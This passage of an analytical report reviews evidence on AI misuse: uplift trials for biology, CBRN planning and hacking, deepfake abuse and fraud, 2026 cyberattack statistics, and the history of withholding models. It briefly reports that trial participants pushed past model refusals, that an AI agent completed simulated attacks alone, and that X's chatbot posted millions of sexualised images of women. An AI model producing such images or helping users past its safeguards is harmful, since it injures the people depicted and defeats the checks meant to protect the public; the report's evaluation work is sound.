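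Reports to the authorities have risen much faster than anything in the surveys. Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026) reports 4,700 US cases of AI-related child abuse in 2023 and more than 67,000 in 2024. This 14-fold rise probably reflects more abuse, but reports also increase when companies search harder and people learn what to report. By no means all of these cases involve a nudify tool.

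All of the surveys also miss victims who don't know they are victims. If a boy makes a fake nude of a classmate and keeps it to himself, she can't report it because she doesn't know it exists. Easier tools may have made this the most common case.

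## Controlled trials of whether AI replaces expertise

A chatbot that explains laboratory work or hacking still leaves most of the work to the user, whereas a nudify website does the whole job. Release dates and prices therefore can't show whether chatbots have removed the skill barrier. To find out, researchers have to give people a task and compare those who have AI with those who don't.

In 2025 trials, AI helped novices a great deal with biology questions on a screen but much less, if at all, in a laboratory. Novices using that year's chatbots also failed most of the hacking tasks in a trial for the British government. By April 2026, AI agents could do all of the tasks with very little human help.

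### How an uplift trial works

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. To measure it, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. One group can use AI models as well as the internet, and the control group can use only the internet. Without a control group, anything people could have found with a search engine would count as the AI's contribution. Random assignment keeps the most motivated or experienced people from ending up mostly in one group.

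Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a substitute task, which may be harmless work that needs similar skills or a written plan that nobody carries out. Experts or instruments then score the results, ideally without anyone knowing which group produced them. Scores for written plans are less certain because experts can only estimate whether a plan would have worked.

The size of effect that a trial can detect depends on the number of people in it and on how often they succeed. Suppose a fraction p1 of the control group would succeed, and a fraction p2 of the AI group. For a 90% chance of a statistically significant result, each group needs roughly

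n = 8.6 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

people. (The 8.6 assumes a one-sided test at the 5% level.) If AI raised success from 18.8% to 40.4%, about 73 people in each group would be enough. If it raised success from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would need about 350 in each, even though the second effect is also roughly a doubling.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of hands-on work, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but no training in laboratory technique. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind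 and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

The five tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

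That interval is wide because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculate that, at the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, but better evidence against a very large effect, since even at the top of the interval only about 17% of novices would have finished.

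The rest of the results lean in AI's favour. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average and did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added the pooled analysis afterwards because completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered comparison.

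The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants were given a laboratory and materials, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. But they couldn't study at home, ask anyone for help or carry on after eight weeks.

The effect on risk is harder to estimate than the uplift. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a later trial found a fivefold uplift, which is nearly double the top of the 2025 interval.

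### Biology questions and written plans

Novices gained much more when they only had to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people eight sets of problems to do on a computer, with up to 13 hours for some sets. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4-fold.

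With AI, the novices beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. On a test of practical virology problems, the novices averaged 27.7%, against 22.2% for experts who could use the internet but not AI. However, neither score is high, and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The design was also weaker than the laboratory trial's, and it drew many answers from rather few people. Ten people without a scientific background answered all the multiple-choice and short-answer questions, alternating in a fixed order between working with and without AI. The other 47 did programming and design tasks, usually one each.

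Writing a plan for a whole project is closer to real misuse than answering separate questions. CSIS reports that in a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

A much larger study at Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller effect. In it, 527 non-experts each wrote a plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Some used an unreleased Amazon model, some worked without it, and some wrote a plan without it and then revised it with the model's help on a second day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

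The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met that standard. Experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 69% of the chemical cases and 19% of the biological ones, yet AI did not materially improve the plans in either field. Amazon then added safeguards and repeated the tests, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

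The study had only 35 to 49 people in each group for each field and corrected for testing many scores at once, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. Extra time could account for some of the gain in the revised plans, because nobody in the control group got a second day to revise without AI.

Earlier work is mostly of historical interest. A 2024 RAND trial, which Gupta and colleagues describe, found no significant difference between biological attack plans written with and without models from summer 2023.

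### Trials by the developers

Developers can test a model before releasing it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) found that only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, had reported a trial with human participants. Anthropic's trial had groups of eight to ten people, who spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon.

Anthropic reports its later trials in the system cards it publishes with new models. The trials are still small, and most participants have been scientists rather than novices. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure.

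| Help available | Participants | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working as an agent, no participant | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The Mythos group did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet. But the newer of the two Opus models scored worse, so a difference of one failure between groups of ten probably means little. The Opus 4.5 group also had four days rather than three to complete its 16 hours of work. Even the best protocol had two critical failures, and a reader who can't spot them is no better off than one whose protocol has ten.

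Two months later, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 by comparing seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and reported a significant uplift. Five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user, wrote plans for a biological catastrophe, and every plan had critical gaps.

The same system card describes a harmless exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The result was more worrying, because two of the three teams led by generalists outscored all three led by specialists. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

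In these exercises, AI made up for a lack of specialist knowledge, but the participants already had a PhD in biology and an AI expert beside them, which a novice would not have. Anthropic also noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. Some expertise still matters, even when the model supplies most of the knowledge.

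### Novices as hackers

Hacking involves no laboratory work, so it should be easier for AI to help with. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a RAND study for the AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, each a series of linked challenges. Half the participants could use AI models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

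Almost nobody finished the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical experience. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions in each attack, so AI may have mainly helped them get started.

Safeguards slightly hindered the people with AI. Half of them had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

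RAND's researchers then tried the same challenges with Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs itself instead of telling a person what to type. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in less than an hour, at a total cost of under $20. The researchers' instructions to the agent contained no real knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a program got stuck.

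This second test included no novices, and someone without technical experience might struggle to install the agent. The target systems also had known weaknesses and no defenders. Still, human participants had mostly failed in the eight hours they were given, so the need for hacking skill on this kind of target had largely disappeared.

AI can also help defenders. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, a study of 58 people, Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri (2025) found that participants with an AI assistant raised fewer false alarms about phishing emails and missed fewer intrusions.

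### Why the laboratory results were weaker

Success rates on screen and in the laboratory differ greatly. The first four rows of the table come from Zhang and colleagues and the last two from Hong and colleagues.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Biology programming task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
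| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Some of the difference arises because more than half of the control group managed to grow cells, so even perfect help could not have doubled the success rate. The long design task is also a reason not to treat all computer-based tasks alike. Everyone who attempted it received the key scientific paper, and the advantage of using AI disappeared. This suggests that AI may help partly by finding the right information, although a mistake in the instructions and some refusals also affected the task.

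The evidence is mixed on whether a lack of tacit knowledge explains the weak laboratory results. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what healthy cells or good technique look like. But AI helped most clearly with growing cells, which scientists traditionally learn from a mentor. That task was also easier for novices without AI than the researchers had expected.

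The AI group had more trouble assembling DNA, and much of that trouble began in planning rather than in lab work. Participants had to choose the right pieces and chemicals from an inventory, and the models often gave them wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. The AI group placed its first orders sooner than the control group but was no more likely to order the right things. Better models could fix those mistakes even if participants' manual skills did not improve.

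Poor use of AI probably also explains some of the shortfall. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. On one molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%, so the novices were discarding good answers or failing to get them. But people in the laboratory trial who used AI more were no better at growing cells, and in Anthropic's protocol trial, the agent working alone did only somewhat better than the typical biologist using the same model. Training people to write better questions would therefore help, but might not help much.

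A task's length may matter as much as whether it is physical. The RAND trial was entirely on computers, yet people with chatbots still failed at long attacks because they had to carry out each step themselves and understand what had gone wrong. An agent removed that burden for software, but in a laboratory someone still has to do the physical work after the model gives advice.

### How long a null result lasts

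A finding of no uplift applies only to models no more capable than those tested, so the slow pace of trials is a serious weakness. A finding of uplift stays valid longer because later models are usually at least as capable, though developers can add safeguards.

| Trial | Models tested | Results published | Approximate age of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Spring 2025 | February 2026 | 9 months |
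| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | February 2026 | 8 months |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Up to August 2025 | May 2026 | 9 months |

Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was under way, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models and helped to run the trial. The project cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, whereas companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

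The hacking trial is the clearest example of a null result going out of date. It found that AI gave little help with the harder attacks, but its newest models were from August 2025, and by April 2026 agents could complete every challenge. The finding therefore held for eight months at most and was obsolete before RAND published it.

The same eight months don't apply to laboratory work. RAND could retest its challenges for less than $20 because software can carry out the whole task, while a new laboratory trial needs people to work in a lab for weeks. Parts of the 2025 result also go out of date at different rates. The 6.6% success rate without AI should remain a useful baseline for years, because it depends mainly on people, equipment and teaching materials. The evidence about choosing sequences and materials depended on errors that newer models may no longer make, so by late 2026 it offered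 little reassurance. The difficulty of the physical work changes more slowly, but Hong and colleagues warn against using even their overall result as an estimate of the worst case.

A null result for closed frontier models applies for longer to someone who can use only open-weight models. If open-weight models trail by four to ten months, the mid-2025 laboratory result would have applied to the best of them until some time between late 2025 and mid-2026. This estimate is rough, since the lag in biology may be different.

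METR proposes running large trials about every six months, with quicker benchmark tests in between. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants have been recruited. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, which isn't possible once people have downloaded the weights. Trials of earlier closed models could serve as a warning about open-weight models, but only if the results came out faster. If they took eight or nine months, they would arrive at about the time the open-weight models caught up.

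## Whether misuse arrived when forecasters expected it

Trials measure what people can do with AI, but people may not do it until years later. In 2019 and 2020, many forecasters expected fake videos of politicians to disrupt elections. People first used fake videos for sexual abuse, which began before most of the forecasts were published. Fraud with cloned voices also started early, though its scale is hard to establish. American political campaigns began spending heavily on AI-generated video only in 2026, mostly for paid advertising.

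### What forecasters expected in 2020

Deeptrace, the company that counted deepfake videos in 2019, warned that without countermeasures deepfakes put "the integrity of democracies around the world" at risk, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. Some commentators were confident that a deepfake would hit the 2020 US presidential election and perhaps upend it. GAO's *Deepfakes* (2020), a briefing by the US Congress's auditors, said more cautiously that deepfakes could influence elections but that people had so far used them mainly for non-consensual pornography.

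Hwang (2020), in *Deepfakes*, a paper for a NATO research centre in Riga, expected crude fakes to become much easier to make but thought detection software would limit their impact. Researchers can train a detector on the many examples of a popular tool's output that appear online. Detectors do badly on fakes from models not covered in their training data, so Hwang expected the greater danger to come from well-funded groups that build their own model and hold back its output until a crucial moment. In a second report that July, he added that the makers of these tailored fakes need time to train the model and enough footage of the target, and must avoid leaving clues to who they are.

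Keir Giles, a British specialist on Russia, called deepfakes the "dog that never barked", arguing that people had heard so much about them that nobody would be fooled. Stanford CIS's *All's Clear for Deepfakes* replied that deepfakes had been "barking" all along, mostly targeting women. One of its examples is the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, who stopped writing for months after a fake sex video of her spread in April 2018.

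Hwang was writing about disinformation, so it is a little unfair to test his forecasts on other harms. But policymakers worried about deepfakes in general, and the results differ a lot:

| Forecast | Political deception | Sexual abuse | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude fakes will get easier to make | Right | Right | Right |
| Detection will largely contain crude fakes | Little harm, but mostly for other reasons | Wrong | No sign of it |
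| Tailored fakes by skilled groups will be the greater threat | Not so far | Wrong | Partly right |

Detection failed to stop abuse through sexual deepfakes because it only shows that a picture is fake, which viewers often know already. Hwang, as quoted by Stanford CIS, had also expected the big platforms to take such fakes down, leaving them only in places "with too few users to have a major effect". But by early 2026 nudify websites had some 40 million visitors a month, and X's own chatbot had posted millions of sexualised pictures of women. Ordinary people did this damage with cheap tools and did not need custom models.

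Hwang assumed that a shortage of footage would limit who could become a target. This held in 2020, but no longer did once some programs needed only one photograph.

### Why political fakes came late

AI-generated videos played "a very minor role" in the 2020 election campaign, according to a VentureBeat article quoted by CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Hwang's second report. RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023), a commentary by the analyst Peter Carlyon, came to the same conclusion and added that the election had been full of other kinds of fakery.

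Hwang had given the main reason in advance, which was that the benefit of a deepfake did not yet outweigh its cost. His reasoning amounts to an inequality. Someone who wants to mislead voters will choose a deepfake over a simpler trick only if

B_d − C_d > B_s − C_s

B is the expected effect on the audience, and C combines the expense, effort and risk of getting caught. The subscript d stands for the deepfake and s for the simpler trick. In 2020, C_d was high because a good deepfake took expertise and weeks of work, while C_s was close to zero.

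Simpler tricks also worked. In May 2019 somebody slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she seemed drunk. One tweet of it had more than 6.3 million views by the end of July. Hwang's examples include a 1978 photograph of a Somali woman that people circulated as a picture of the congresswoman Ilhan Omar, who was born in 1982. CSIS's *Trust Your Eyes?* reports that eight people died in riots in India in 2018 after a video spread on WhatsApp that seemed to show a child being kidnapped. The footage was real, but it came from a Pakistani child-safety campaign.

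Cheaper deepfakes therefore don't automatically lead to more political deception. Even if C_d fell to C_s, a deepfake would still have to persuade people better than a false caption does, and there is little reason to think it would. People often share political fakes because they like the message. Carlyon describes a picture of football fans in Madrid waving a giant Palestinian flag. The picture looked like something from a video game, but millions of people viewed it. Organised propagandists could also use cheap human labour. In remarks reported in ETCentric's *Quality of Deepfakes and Textfakes Increase Potential Impact*, Hwang said that Russia's Internet Research Agency achieved a lot with cheap workers and simple technology, and probably had little to gain from even small AI projects.

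Detection software helped less. Carlyon cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which the leading detector gave a convincing fake video of Vladimir Putin an 8% chance of being artificial. Human participants put the chance at 70%, partly because they could consider whether Putin would really behave like that. This is only one video, but the result fits Hwang's other prediction, that investigators would keep exposing fakes from their context.

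The closest thing to the predicted election hoax came in Slovakia in 2023, when a generated audio clip seemed to show leading politicians planning to rig the vote. People quickly identified it as fake. The politicians whose voices it imitated said it had not changed the result, though this was their opinion and not a measurement. Still, one monitoring group flagged 345,000 posts of election disinformation, so the clip was a tiny part of it.

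A tailored fake that fooled everyone might never enter the record, which is a fair objection to any claim that such fakes don't exist. The objection is weaker for videos of famous politicians, who can deny having said something and usually have witnesses.

### What changed by the 2026 US elections

Campaigns used far more AI-generated video in the November 2026 elections. Nieman Lab, citing Poynter, put spending to promote AI-generated advertisements at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That implies spending of only about $60,000 in 2024, which is the main reason the ratio is so large.

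Most of the money can't simply be counted as spending on deception, because the uses ranged from stand-ins for stock footage to deepfakes, Fortune reported in October. One deepfake showed a candidate for the Senate in Texas delivering an invented monologue. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose that AI was used.

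Whether a video disclosed its use of AI is a separate question from whether it deceived voters. An unlabelled AI picture of an empty factory breaks a norm of openness, but it gives voters no false belief about what a candidate said. A labelled clip that puts words in an opponent's mouth warns viewers, though some will miss the label. So at least 154 of the 220 videos were undisclosed, but the number that misled anyone could be much lower, and neither count measures whether votes changed.

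Deepfakes thus came into large-scale political use about six years after the 2020 warnings. Most were advertisements that campaigns paid to promote, rather than the secret hoaxes just before polling day that forecasters had imagined. Cost probably explains much of this. For a campaign that needs footage, AI is much cheaper than hiring a film crew, but it saves a hoaxer no money because false captions were already free.

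### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

AI-enabled fraud came before the forecasts. According to CSIS, by 2019 criminals had already used an AI imitation of an executive's voice to get $243,000 from a British energy company by phone. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System* (Bateman, 2020) then set out ten feasible ways criminals could use synthetic voices and video for financial crime.

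Fakes suit fraudsters much better than political hoaxers, because a fraudster's fake has to convince only one person for a few minutes, no journalist examines it, and success pays immediately. The fraud matches Hwang's idea of a tailored fake in one respect, since the criminal picks a particular voice to fool a particular employee. But by 2023 this no longer took a custom model or a skilled team, because a commercial voice clone cost $5.

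It is much harder to say how fast this fraud has grown. Loss figures depend on victims reporting scams, and in a February 2026 poll, AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), only 28% of people said they had reported one to local or state authorities, and 15% to federal law enforcement. If people who report lose about as much as those who don't, a federal total covers about a seventh of the losses. If publicity then raised the share who report from 15% to 20%, the total would rise by a third without any increase in fraud.

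Someone then has to establish that AI was involved. Telephone calls usually aren't recorded, so investigators may have only the victim's belief that the voice was cloned. A victim may mistake a good human mimic for a clone, and one who never suspects a clone won't mention it. A recording, a seized computer or the records of the company that sold the voice service would be much better evidence.

Surveys can count losses that victims never reported, but victims may not know whether AI was used. In Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), a survey of 4,682 American adults that spring, 17% said they had at some time lost money to a cyberattack or digital scam. That figure includes the many scams that need no fake voice or face, so it is an upper limit on the share of people who have knowingly lost money to a cloned voice, and the true share could be far smaller.

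The forecasters were therefore right that this fraud would happen, and the first known case came before most people could have made a convincing clone. The available figures can't show whether the fraud increased sharply when cloning became cheap.

### Cyberattacks as the current test

For cyberattacks, the warnings and the evidence are only months apart. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found that the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. Someone extrapolating that trend would have expected a model this capable in November 2026.

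In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The article, published on 3 November, reports that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly found flaws.

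Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but it published no count. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that companies in Japan told the country's privacy regulator about fewer than 200 breaches a month from April to June, and then about 830 in the first 16 days of October.

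Other figures are much less alarming. Edelman's polls for Epoch AI, run with the polling company Ipsos, found no detectable change after Claude Fable 5 came out in June. In November, the French site Clubic reported figures from the security firm VulnCheck showing that attackers were still exploiting only about 1.4% of recorded software flaws.

| Source | Place and period | What it counts | Result |
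|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman | United States, June and September 2026 | Adults who say they had a cyber incident | No detectable rise |
| VulnCheck | 2026 to mid-November | Share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit | Steady, near 1.4% |
| NCSC | Britain, since September 2026 | AI-assisted attacks seen by the agency | "A marked rise", no number |
| *Double Trouble* | Japan, April to 16 October 2026 | Breaches reported by companies | 830 in 16 days, from under 200 a month |
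| *AI Hacking Incidents* | Worldwide, to 17 November 2026 | Published reports of attacks using AI | 177, up from 80 in all of 2025 |

These results conflict much less than they seem to. The second American poll took place in September, and Stewart (2026) listed its findings in *The Epoch Brief* on 8 October. The British rise began in September and the sharpest Japanese rise in October, so the poll was probably too early to show most of a similar rise in the United States.

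The poll also asked individuals, whereas the British and Japanese figures concern organisations. Someone whose details leak from a restaurant chain may never find out. "No detectable rise" also does not rule out a real one. Suppose each poll had 2,000 respondents and 10% of them reported an incident in June. An increase to 11.5% in September would usually be too small to distinguish from chance, even though it would mean 15% more people had been affected.

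VulnCheck's steady percentage is the easiest figure to misread, because the number of exploited flaws can rise while the percentage stays flat. Researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. If 1.4% of them were exploited in both years, the number of exploited flaws at least doubled, from 700 or fewer to about 1,400. The percentage stayed flat because the number of flaws defenders found grew as fast as the number attackers used. The 2026 percentage may still rise, as attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws.

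The number of recorded flaws doesn't measure harm either. Epoch AI (2026) warns that part of the surge may come from more people looking for bugs. It also raised its count of serious flaws in the busiest month before Mythos from about 440 to about 490, because official records change after publication.

Even if only a small share of flaws is exploited, those flaws matter because a single one can let attackers into thousands of companies. *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), by the law firm Clyde & Co, cites a Verizon report in which exploited flaws were behind 31% of breaches. Many of the attacks seen in Britain didn't depend on newly discovered flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency: "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agency found that attackers were combining ready-made hacking software, originally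 built for security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Such attacks can multiply without changing VulnCheck's percentage.

The British and Japanese evidence have opposite weaknesses. The British agency describes attacks in which AI played a part but doesn't say how many there were, and some may have replaced attacks that people would have carried out by hand. The hacking software is also noisy and easy for defenders to notice, which could make AI's share of attacks look larger than it is.

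Reports of data breaches in Japan rose sharply, but there is little proof that AI was responsible. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI. Reports rose about fivefold, from about 10 a day in September (303 in total, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026)) to about 52 a day in October. The number of separate attacks probably rose less, because a single attack on a cloud provider can force many of its customers to file a report. A private survey described in Tuoi Tre News' *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (2026) found a surge in breaches of this type, for example through companies that send emails for others. However, the regulator's figures leave out banks and telecommunications companies.

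One explanation for Japan's sudden rise in cyberattacks is that AI removed a skill barrier peculiar to the country. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* claims that foreign hackers used to avoid Japanese companies because of the language barrier. This explanation is plausible for fraudulent emails, which have to sound natural. It explains less about attacks on websites, which run much the same software everywhere.

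*AI Hacking Incidents* has the clearest rules for deciding whether AI was involved. It counts a case as confirmed if the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI and has evidence such as usage records or recovered prompts. Of the 289 attacks it lists since 2023, 146 meet that standard and another 33 are suspected. The share of cases in which AI carried out some of the attack itself rose from none of the 27 in 2024 to 13 of the 80 in 2025 and 79 of the 177 in 2026.

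The tally surely misses a lot. Anthropic (2026) analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. The number of accounts isn't the number of attacks, and many of the users may have achieved nothing, but these accounts all came from a single provider.

The evidence makes a real increase in misuse in the autumn of 2026 more likely than not. Its size is unknown, and ordinary Americans had not noticed it by September. The Five Eyes' forecast of months rather than years looks right so far. Richard Horne, who runs the British agency, warned in November of an "unprecedented rise" over the coming months, but it is too early to judge his warning.

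### What sets the delay

The delay between a barrier falling and visible harm ranged from none to several years. Sexual deepfakes had no delay, because the first users of the technique were already making pornography. For hacking, the delay was about five months. Researchers showed in April 2026 that an AI agent could complete attacks that had defeated most novices, and the British agency dates the rise from September. Easy tools for AI-generated video arrived in 2023, and political campaigns took around three years to spend heavily on it. Most of what they made was advertising.

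Motive explains much of the difference. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Harm therefore comes soonest where many people already want to cause it and lack only the means. Many men and boys wanted sexual pictures of women they knew, and many criminals wanted to break into companies, but far fewer people wanted to fake a politician's speech.

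Misuse takes longer to arrive when people already have other ways to do the same thing. Political hoaxers had false captions and cheap labour, so a better tool gave them little. Hackers already had attack kits, but an AI agent can search thousands of systems for a forgotten password nonstop, at a price no kit or hired person could match. Before generative AI, making a fake nude of a classmate took photo-editing skill that most teenagers lacked.

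Misuse arrives sooner when people can make money from it, because someone then has a reason to turn the tool into a product others can use. Nudify sites charge their users, and hackers can sell stolen data or demand a ransom. Political deception has no such obvious customer, and AI-generated video was used instead in political advertising, which does have one.

Slow or patchy reporting can make misuse appear to arrive years later than it did. Japanese companies must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, so the October surge was public by the end of the month. Fake nudes made by schoolchildren, however, became widely known only in 2023, four years after the first simple tool. Many victims of cloned-voice fraud never tell any authority, so this crime could have grown several-fold before official figures showed it.

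## What withholding models and limiting compute has bought

When many people already want to cause a particular kind of harm, as with hacking, misuse can follow within months of the tools becoming available. Delaying that availability could therefore be valuable, and since 2019 developers have tried to do so by keeping models private, letting users in gradually and removing dangerous material from training data. Governments have also restricted chip sales. Keeping a model private has usually delayed a public equivalent by four months to two years. Limits on computing can slow companies that train frontier models, but they do almost nothing to stop someone making fake pictures at home.

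### GPT-2 and its successors

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue any piece of text, and said it would hold back the full version because people might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a version less than a tenth of the size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

Outsiders rebuilt the full model before OpenAI released it. In June a student in Munich, Connor Leahy, said he had done so, but decided not to publish his version. On 22 August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy they had trained with about $50,000 worth of donated cloud computing. OpenAI's restriction had worked for just over six months. For the last two and a half months of the staged release, people could already download a very similar model.

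OpenAI used the delay in releasing the full model to do research. It built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, and partners at Cornell University surveyed people on how credible they found the output. Respondents rated the full model 6.91 out of 10 and the half-sized version released in August 6.72, so the final stage of the delay withheld very little extra ability to deceive. In November OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that the delay had helped or that the danger had been small. Many researchers had accused the company from the start of exaggerating the danger.

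Training GPT-2 in 2019 took roughly $43,000 of computing. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported in early 2026 that he could train a model of the same quality for about $73, a fall of about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, someone with $1,000 would have waited about four years to be able to afford the training, but they could get the model after six months because two people with a larger budget released their copy for free.

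The delay was much longer for GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through its own servers from June 2020. An international research project released BLOOM, the first openly downloadable model of similar size, 25 months later in July 2022, but it was generally weaker. GPT-3 was so expensive and difficult to build that few organisations could produce an equivalent and afford to give it away. By 2026 several well-funded companies were publishing weights as part of their business, and the usual delay had shrunk to months.

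OpenAI could also see what people were trying to do with GPT-3 because it hosted the model. The company had worried most about disinformation, but in 2022 it wrote that the misuse it had found included spam for dubious medical products. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of this information.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, an image generator, in April 2022 and admitted users from a waiting list. It had removed many sexual and violent pictures from the training data, and it forbade users to upload realistic faces or make pictures of public figures. On 22 August, Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model of roughly similar quality that ran on a good gaming graphics card. Training it reportedly cost about $600,000.

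The two dates are four and a half months apart, but OpenAI's caution may not account for the whole gap. Stable Diffusion was a separate design from DALL-E 2, made by a team that had already been working on image generators, so it might have come out in August whatever OpenAI did in April.

OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 five weeks after Stable Diffusion's release. It kept its content rules, which could still prevent misuse of DALL-E 2, but anyone it turned away could now use Stable Diffusion instead. The first "Celebrity" model appeared on Civitai in November. OpenAI had used the months of restricted access to improve its filters. There is little sign that schools, police or legislators used that time to prepare for fake nudes, and Britain's law against creating them was still years away.

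### The hacking models of 2026

Claude Mythos Preview could find flaws in software and build complete attacks on its own. In April 2026 Anthropic limited it to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

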